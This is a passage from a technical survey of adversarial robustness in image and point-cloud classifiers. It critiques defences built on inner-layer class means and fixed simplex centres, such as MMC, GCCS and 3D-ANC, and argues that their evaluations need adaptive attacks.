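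$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[g(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big] \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[g(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big].$$

The left side is the robust accuracy, and the right side is what the experiment measured. The difference can be large. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was far more accurate on perturbations computed for another network than on those computed for itself.

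A nearest-mean classifier on raw pixels illustrates how much stronger an attack can be when it is designed for the classifier under attack. The squared distance to the mean of class $c$, minus the squared distance to the mean of class $k$, equals $2\langle x, \mu_k-\mu_c\rangle$ plus a constant. The strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack towards class $k$ therefore moves each colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $\mu_k-\mu_c$. A perturbation of the same size with unrelated signs has far less effect, just as random noise did on the full network. The signs of a perturbation designed for a deep network's final output may be nearly unrelated to those of $\mu_k-\mu_c$.

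Collapse builds up more slowly in adversarially trained networks, so their early-layer classifiers may be less accurate than those of standard networks, even on clean images. Comparing how much accuracy each network loses under attack would therefore be more informative than comparing the accuracy that remains.

The attacks also differ. Perturbations computed for robust networks often look like the wrong class to humans. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) discuss this property in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Such perturbations could easily shift an early-layer classifier from either network. Testing both early-layer classifiers on both sets of attacked images would check this. If the standard network's classifier did worse on the perturbations made for the robust network than on those made for its own network, its apparent advantage would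 come at least partly from facing an easier attack.

### Aiming the attack at the layer

Swapping the attacks would make the comparison fairer, but it would still give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A proper test needs what *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished classifier. The paper also recommends running several attacks and scoring each image by the most damaging one.

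A nearest-mean classifier is straightforward to attack with PGD, because the distances are smooth functions of the pixels wherever the network itself is smooth. PGD can treat $-\lVert h^{(j)}(x)-\mu_c^{(j)}\rVert^2$ as the score of class $c$ and compute gradients through the first $j$ layers. Distances between vectors of 65,536 numbers can be very large, so the class probabilities may round to exactly 0 and 1, which leaves no gradient to follow. Rescaling the scores avoids this problem, as does working directly with the difference between the distance to the correct class mean and the distance to the nearest wrong one.

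Even an attack aimed at a specific defence may be too weak to test it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking this by running the same attack on a version of the defence modified so that it is certainly vulnerable. If the attack fails there, its failure against the original defence is little evidence of robustness.

Su and colleagues report no attack of this kind on their early-layer classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) provide the closest evidence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer of a ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Attacking the final output at 8/255 lowered accuracy only slightly at all but the last few layers, but attacking a particular layer's classifier lowered that classifier's accuracy to zero at every depth they show.

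A nearest-mean rule is also a linear classifier, with its weights fixed by the class means, so its accuracy would probably fall well below 40% under an attack aimed at it, though it might not fall to zero. A trained linear classifier can give large weights to directions in which features vary little, which improves accuracy but makes it easier to attack. The nearest-mean rule doesn't adjust its weights for this variation.

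A related defence, Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), failed in much the same way. It classifies an image by the labels of its 75 nearest training images at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel tested it with an adaptive attack that made the image's first-layer features resemble those of an image from another class, assuming that its later-layer features would then do the same. Sitawarin and Wagner's *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) attacked all the layers at once. Counting neighbours gives no useful gradient, because a training image either is among the nearest or isn't, so they replaced the count with a smooth approximation. On MNIST, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, the classifier's accuracy was 88.9% under the first attack and 17.4% under the second.

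### A defence built from class averages

Sun and colleagues built a complete classifier from the class averages of inner layers. They used the two networks in which they had tracked features under attack, a ResNet20 with collapse in several late layers and an ordinary ResNet18. After each block of layers, they averaged the training features of each class and scaled the average to length 1. For a new image, they computed the cosine between its features and each class average at every block, then summed the cosines over the blocks to get one score per class. They left the most collapsed layers out of this sum.

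If the highest score is below 0.6855, the method flags the image as attacked. On the ResNet20, this rule caught 80.3% of the attacked images. The network labels unflagged images as usual. For flagged images, the method takes a vote among blocks 2, 3 and 4, with each block choosing the class whose average has the highest cosine similarity.

| Method | ResNet20, clean / attacked | ResNet18, clean / attacked |
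|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 92.0% / 4.9% | 92.2% / 4.9% |
| Detection and vote | 82.8% / 44.2% | 80.0% / 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.6% / 52.9% | 78.5% / 50.7% |

The method lowers clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points, presumably because it flags some clean images and sends them to the less accurate vote. Sun and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off and argue that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that others have overlooked.

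The attacks don't support that claim. They were the same AutoPGD attacks used in the feature tracking, computed to raise the network's own cross-entropy without accounting for the threshold or the vote. The adversarially trained networks were tested with attacks on the same outputs that were scored. Both sets of accuracies are upper bounds, but those for the adversarially trained networks are much tighter, so the second and third rows of the table are not directly comparable.

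Sun and colleagues also used attacked images to set the threshold and choose the blocks, and all their attacked images came from the test set. On the ResNet20, the four combinations of blocks they tried scored between 36.3% and 44.2%. With 10,000 images, picking the best of four probably inflates the result only a little. Tuning the choice to an attacker who ignores the middle blocks is the larger problem.

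An attacker who knew the method could add a term to the loss that pulls the features in the middle blocks towards the average of one wrong class. PGD could optimise this term directly because cosines are smooth. If this worked, that class would win the vote. The highest similarity score would also rise, possibly above the threshold at which the method skips the vote. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did something similar to a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built from inner-layer classifiers. Their adapted attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

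Su and colleagues asked whether the early layers do well on attacked images because their clusters are tighter or because their features are more stable. The ResNet18, which lacked pronounced clustering, did slightly better under attack than the ResNet20. Tight clusters therefore don't seem necessary for early layers to do well on attacked images, though the two networks also differ in architecture.

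### Where an attack takes effect

The evidence consistently indicates that attacks on the final output change the predicted class late in the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers. *FACM* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on inner layers can correctly classify images that fool the final classifier.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) traces the vulnerability of VGG and ResNet networks to the early layers that extract simple features, rather than to the last layers. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained different parts of these networks with and without attacked images, and found that retraining only the later layers was not enough to make a network robust. Attacked images also produced statistically different features from clean images in the early layers,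 which is further evidence that the two kinds of image can be distinguished.

Gradual amplification could explain both findings. For example, an attack might shift an image's features by 3% of the distance to a wrong class mean at the output of a network's first stage. If each of the next four stages multiplies this share by 2.4, the shift grows to 7%, 17%, 41% and then 100%. An image that starts at its own class mean stays on the right side of the boundary through the first four stages and crosses it in the fifth, although every stage after the first amplifies the shift by the same factor.

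Retraining the last stage might stop this particular perturbation, but the attacker can compute a new one for the retrained network. The zero accuracies under attacks aimed at the early-layer classifiers suggest that even the earliest features are vulnerable to such a perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on early layers did not fool the later ones, so different layers are sensitive to different perturbations. An early-layer classifier that stays accurate under an attack on the final output may simply be sensitive to other changes in the image.

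## Defences that fix the class means in advance

Several defences choose widely separated class means before training and force the features towards them, or do something similar. The separation is meant to make the network robust. Most of these defences looked robust in their first tests, but the best-known one lost nearly all its robust accuracy under an attack aimed directly at the fixed class means.

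### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, or MMC. Before training, they choose a centre $\mu_c^*$ for each class. In their main experiments every centre has length 10, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With ten classes, this gives a simplex whose vertices are 14.9 apart. The centres never move, and training minimises

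$$\tfrac12\lVert h(x)-\mu_y^*\rVert^2$$

for each image $x$ with label $y$. The network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centre. The geometry of NC2 and the decision rule of NC4 are therefore in place from the start, and training only has to pull the features in.

Pang and colleagues objected to cross-entropy because it depends only on the differences between scores, which leaves features free to spread out as the loss falls. An older method, center loss, pulls features towards class centres that the network learns during training. It must be combined with cross-entropy, since otherwise the features and centres can all shrink to zero. Fixing the centres in advance prevents this. Pang and colleagues also argued that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning, and that dense clusters would surround each image with enough of them. But density in feature space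 adds no examples in pixel space, where the attacker makes changes.

They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 without attacked images and tested it with untargeted PGD.

| Loss | Clean | 8/255, 10 rounds | 8/255, 50 rounds | 16/255, 10 rounds | 16/255, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 11.6% |
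| MMC, simplex centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 17.5% |

The random centres also have length 10 but point in arbitrary directions. They are typically about 14.1 apart, only 5% closer together than the simplex vertices, so most of the apparent gain came from pulling features towards fixed points of any kind.

Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the new loss. Untargeted PGD maximised the distance from the centre of the correct class, and targeted PGD minimised the distance to the centre of one wrong class. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on many slightly altered copies of an image. Accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as the number of copies rose from 128 to 8,192, ending close to the accuracy under ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as evidence that the robustness was real.

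Their own results already gave some reason for doubt. At 16/255, 50 rounds of the targeted attack left 13.4% of images correctly classified, but the untargeted attack left 17.5%. An image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so the untargeted attack had missed perturbations that existed. They also tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that works. Against MMC, its untargeted version needed perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 0.17, or 43/255. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than one brightness level per colour value, whereas the PGD attack could change each value by up to eight.

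### A Gaussian cloud at each vertex

*Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020) fixes the shape of each cluster as well as its position. Its Gaussian class-conditional simplex (GCCS) loss applies to the network's final outputs, one per class. The target for class $i$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $70\,e_i$ and variance 1 in every direction, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate axis. These means form a simplex once their average is subtracted. Any two are 99 apart, so the boundary between two classes lies 49.5 standard deviations from either mean.

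In each batch, they estimate the mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ of every class and compare them with the target values $\mu_{T,i}$ and $\Sigma_T$ through a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal L_i = \log\frac{|\Sigma_T|}{|\Sigma_i|} - C + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T^{-1}\Sigma_i) + (\mu_{T,i}-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(\mu_{T,i}-\mu_i).$$

The trace term grows when a cluster is too wide, and the logarithm term grows when it is too narrow. GCCS therefore stops short of complete collapse, whereas MMC reaches its minimum when every feature sits exactly on its centre. The difference is small in practice, because the target distributions for ten classes have an NC1 trace of about 0.018. A further term, with weight 0.2, controls the tails of the clusters.

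On clean CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet18 scored 83.0% with GCCS and 78.6% with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy baseline is weak, since Sun and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18 reached 92.2%. A stronger network scored 96.2% with GCCS and 95.8% with cross-entropy.

In the robustness curves that Ali and colleagues published, GCCS was more accurate under five rounds of PGD than cross-entropy and three methods that limit a network's gradients. But the largest radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.006 of an image's maximum brightness. That is at most about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, less than a fifth of the usual 8. On MNIST the largest radius was 0.1, a third of the radius at which Mądry and colleagues trained. Ali and colleagues left out adversarial training because it takes so much computation, and they report no attack adapted to their loss.

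### What remained under a direct attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. MMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

The network's highest class score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The geometry explains these values. If a score is minus the squared distance to a class centre, an image exactly at its own centre scores 0 for the right class and about −222 for each wrong one. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives each wrong class a probability below $10^{-96}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

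Dividing the scores by a large constant helps with this problem, but it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then stopped using the probabilities. For each wrong class, they changed the image to bring its features closer to that class's centre. They counted an image as robust only if all these attempts failed.

GCCS could cause the same problem. An output of 70 for the right class and 0 for the others gives each wrong class a probability of about $4\times10^{-31}$. The gradient is similarly small and can vanish before it reaches the pixels, so the published curves may partly reflect a failing attack.

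Tramèr and colleagues write that MMC's original evaluation contained no adaptive attacks, but the published paper does report some. One was a targeted attack that minimised the same distance as the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, yet it left 26.6% of images correctly classified at 8/255 after 50 rounds. Much of the difference between the two results is probably due to the number of targets, since the MMC attack tried one wrong class per image and the later attack tried all nine. If an attack on any one wrong class left 26.6% of images correctly classified, and the nine outcomes were independent, fewer than one image in 100,000 would still be correctly classified after all nine attacks. Real outcomes are correlated, because some images are harder to attack than others, but trying one target is clearly a much weaker test than trying all nine.

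The original untargeted attack had a different flaw. It maximised the distance from the correct centre, but features can move away from that centre without approaching any other. If they move perpendicular to the simplex, their squared distances to all ten centres grow by the same amount, so the attack's loss rises but the nearest centre, and therefore the prediction, stays the same.

### Separated features can still move too far

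MMC fixes the size of the simplex but does not limit how far a change in pixels can move the features. If an image's features are exactly at its class centre, they are 7.45 from the nearest decision boundary. By the margin formula, guaranteed robustness at 8/255 then requires a Lipschitz constant below about 4.3, but the MMC loss does not penalise larger values.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, make the same point about classifiers that compare features with a stored prototype for each class, and therefore limit the sensitivity of the network that computes the features. For every training image $x$, they draw a copy $x'$ with Gaussian noise and add the penalty

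$$\left[\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2 - L^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right]_+ ,$$

where the bracket counts as zero when its content is negative. The network pays only when the noise moves its features more than $L$ times as far as it moved the image. Khan and colleagues note that a very small $L$ is not ideal either, because it also draws the classes together and shrinks the margin.

The experiments covered three types of final classifier, each tested on features from networks trained with and without the penalty. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.20. All the models without the penalty essentially failed, including the one with prototypes. None of them used adversarial training.

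Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical, because random noise only samples the network's sensitivity. The noise can easily miss the worst direction. For example, a linear map might stretch one of MNIST's 784 pixel directions tenfold and map all the others to zero. With $L=1$, only about one noisy copy in 200 would trigger the penalty, although an attacker could use that direction every time. Penalising the movement caused by PGD perturbations would cover the worst directions better, but it would take about as much computation as adversarial training.

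### A fixed simplex for point clouds

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI 2026) defends networks that classify point clouds, which describe an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. It replaces the network's final layer with weight vectors that form a simplex, and trains the features of each class to line up with that class's vector.

Classes in point-cloud datasets often differ greatly in size. ModelNet40, a collection of objects in 40 classes, has about 900 chairs and less than a tenth as many bowls. Huang and colleagues therefore let training rotate the simplex as a whole without changing its angles. They add a loss term that pulls features towards their own class mean and away from the nearest other class mean. They also remove outlying points from an object before classifying it.

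The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 for three network architectures, averaged over five attacks.

| Network | No defence | Adversarial training | Simplex layer only | Full 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5% | 25.3% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| DGCNN | 27.2% | 28.6% | 74.7% | 80.9% |
| PCT | 47.5% | 41.4% | 75.8% | 77.3% |

The fixed simplex accounts for most of the reported gain. The attacks have no common radius because they change objects in different ways. IFGM moves points along the gradient for 100 rounds, with steps of 0.02 and a clipping threshold of 0.5, on objects scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, while another attack deletes 200 of an object's 2,048 points.

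The comparison with adversarial training is unconvincing. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned that baseline on IFGM attacks, but PointNet then scored only 15.1% under IFGM, and its average over the five attacks was lower than with no defence. A competently trained baseline should do better against the attack used to train it.

The results for 3D-ANC also look like those of MMC before its re-evaluation. IFGM reduces the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 1.6%, but accuracy with the defence was 80.2%, almost the same as the 80.4% after deleting 200 points. IFGM may have lost its useful gradients. Attacks designed to preserve an object's shape did more damage. Two of them reduced DGCNN to 28.4% and 31.9% with the full defence, compared with 2.5% and 4.8% without it. Huang and colleagues report no attack adapted to the defence and did not combine the defence with adversarial training. The obvious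 next test would be an attack that includes the outlier filter and moves an object's features towards each wrong class's weight vector in turn.

### Separate blocks of features

In *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) argue for a different structure from the simplex. They divide the features into equal blocks, one for each class, and add a term to the cross-entropy loss that penalises activity outside the block for an image's own class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the penalty suppresses the remaining twelve for every image. The penalty doesn't restrict activity within a block, so photographs of one class from different angles can stay distinct. Samanta and colleagues expect the nearly inactive features to absorb perturbations that would otherwise push an image into another class.

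If each class mean lies in its own block of features and all the means have the same length, any two are perpendicular. Subtracting their average then gives a simplex, just as it does for the coordinate axes, so the contrast with a simplex is smaller than has been suggested. The real difference is that the block structure allows scatter within each block. Assigning particular features to particular classes cannot affect robustness by itself, because rotating all the features and the final weights to match leaves the predictions for every image unchanged.

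Samanta and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee for perturbations added to the features rather than to the input. The guarantee therefore has the same gap as the other arguments from separation.

Their experiments fit this objection. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was 2.44 with the penalty and 0.77 without it. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty also generally tightened clusters, and it improved accuracy under Gaussian noise and under one-step attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. But under 20 rounds of PGD, the network did about as well as one trained with cross-entropy alone. The attack needed no adaptation, because the penalty is applied only during training and the trained network is an ordinary one. Samanta and colleagues did not combine the penalty with adversarial training.

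### Compact classes, one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the geometry of every hidden layer. They train the layers one after another and freeze each layer before starting on the next. The loss for a layer is

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right| + \beta L_{\mathrm{CE}},$$

where $d_F$ is the average squared distance between features of different classes and $d_B$ the average within a class. A temporary linear classifier with fixed random weights supplies the cross-entropy term. The target $\alpha$ is slightly above 1.

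This target is very far from neural collapse, in which $d_B$ goes to zero and the ratio to infinity. With ten balanced classes, a ratio of 1.1 means the total scatter within classes is about eleven times the separation between them. If the method makes a network more robust, near-complete collapse cannot be the reason, at least in the layers that stay close to this target.

Ren and colleagues trained networks with three fully connected layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. As attacks grew stronger, accuracy fell more slowly than in a conventionally trained network, and the deeper layers were the most robust. Their main tests use the one-step gradient attack and Gaussian noise, neither adapted to the method, and the results appear as curves. A one-step attack is an especially weak test for these networks because their activation function, tanh, flattens out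 for large inputs and passes back very little gradient there, so a single gradient may point in a poor direction. Ren and colleagues discuss adversarial training as a computationally demanding alternative but do not combine it with their method.

### Adding a fixed simplex to adversarial training

Only the experiments by Pang and colleagues show what a fixed simplex adds to adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at 8/255, with either cross-entropy or MMC as the loss. The table gives test accuracy under 50 rounds of untargeted PGD.

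| Attacks used in training | Loss | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

When training uses targeted attacks, MMC gains 5.7 points at 8/255. With untargeted attacks, the standard choice, cross-entropy does equally well at that radius, and the fixed simplex adds only 1.1 points of robust accuracy and 0.9 points of clean accuracy.

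The jump from 16.0% to 45.1% at 16/255 is hard to believe. When the evaluation radius doubles, accuracy falls by 32 points for the network trained with cross-entropy but by only 8 for the MMC network. In the grid of Ding and colleagues, larger networks trained at radii up to 24/255 never exceeded 24.6% under attacks of 16/255. The targeted attack again reduced accuracy slightly further than the untargeted one, to 44.7%, so the untargeted attack had again missed successful perturbations.

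The gain of 1.1 points at 8/255 is more plausible but too small to rely on. With 10,000 test images, chance produces differences of about 0.7 points between two equally robust networks. Training settings can make a larger difference, and in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, changing the weight decay moved the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 3.5 points. The MMC network was also tested with the same kind of attack that had overstated MMC's robustness without adversarial training, so its true advantage could be smaller or negative. Tramèr and colleagues did not report a test of MMC with adversarial training, but they found that many defences made adversarial training worse when added to it, because the attack used in training was too weak against the modified network.

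A large gain from fixing the centres would be surprising, since adversarial training with cross-entropy already produces a simplex on the training images if it continues long enough. Fixing the centres may produce it sooner, but the network still has to learn to keep attacked images near them. To measure any remaining benefit, one could train networks with fixed and learned final layers under identical settings, then attack both with AutoAttack and with the feature attack on every wrong class.
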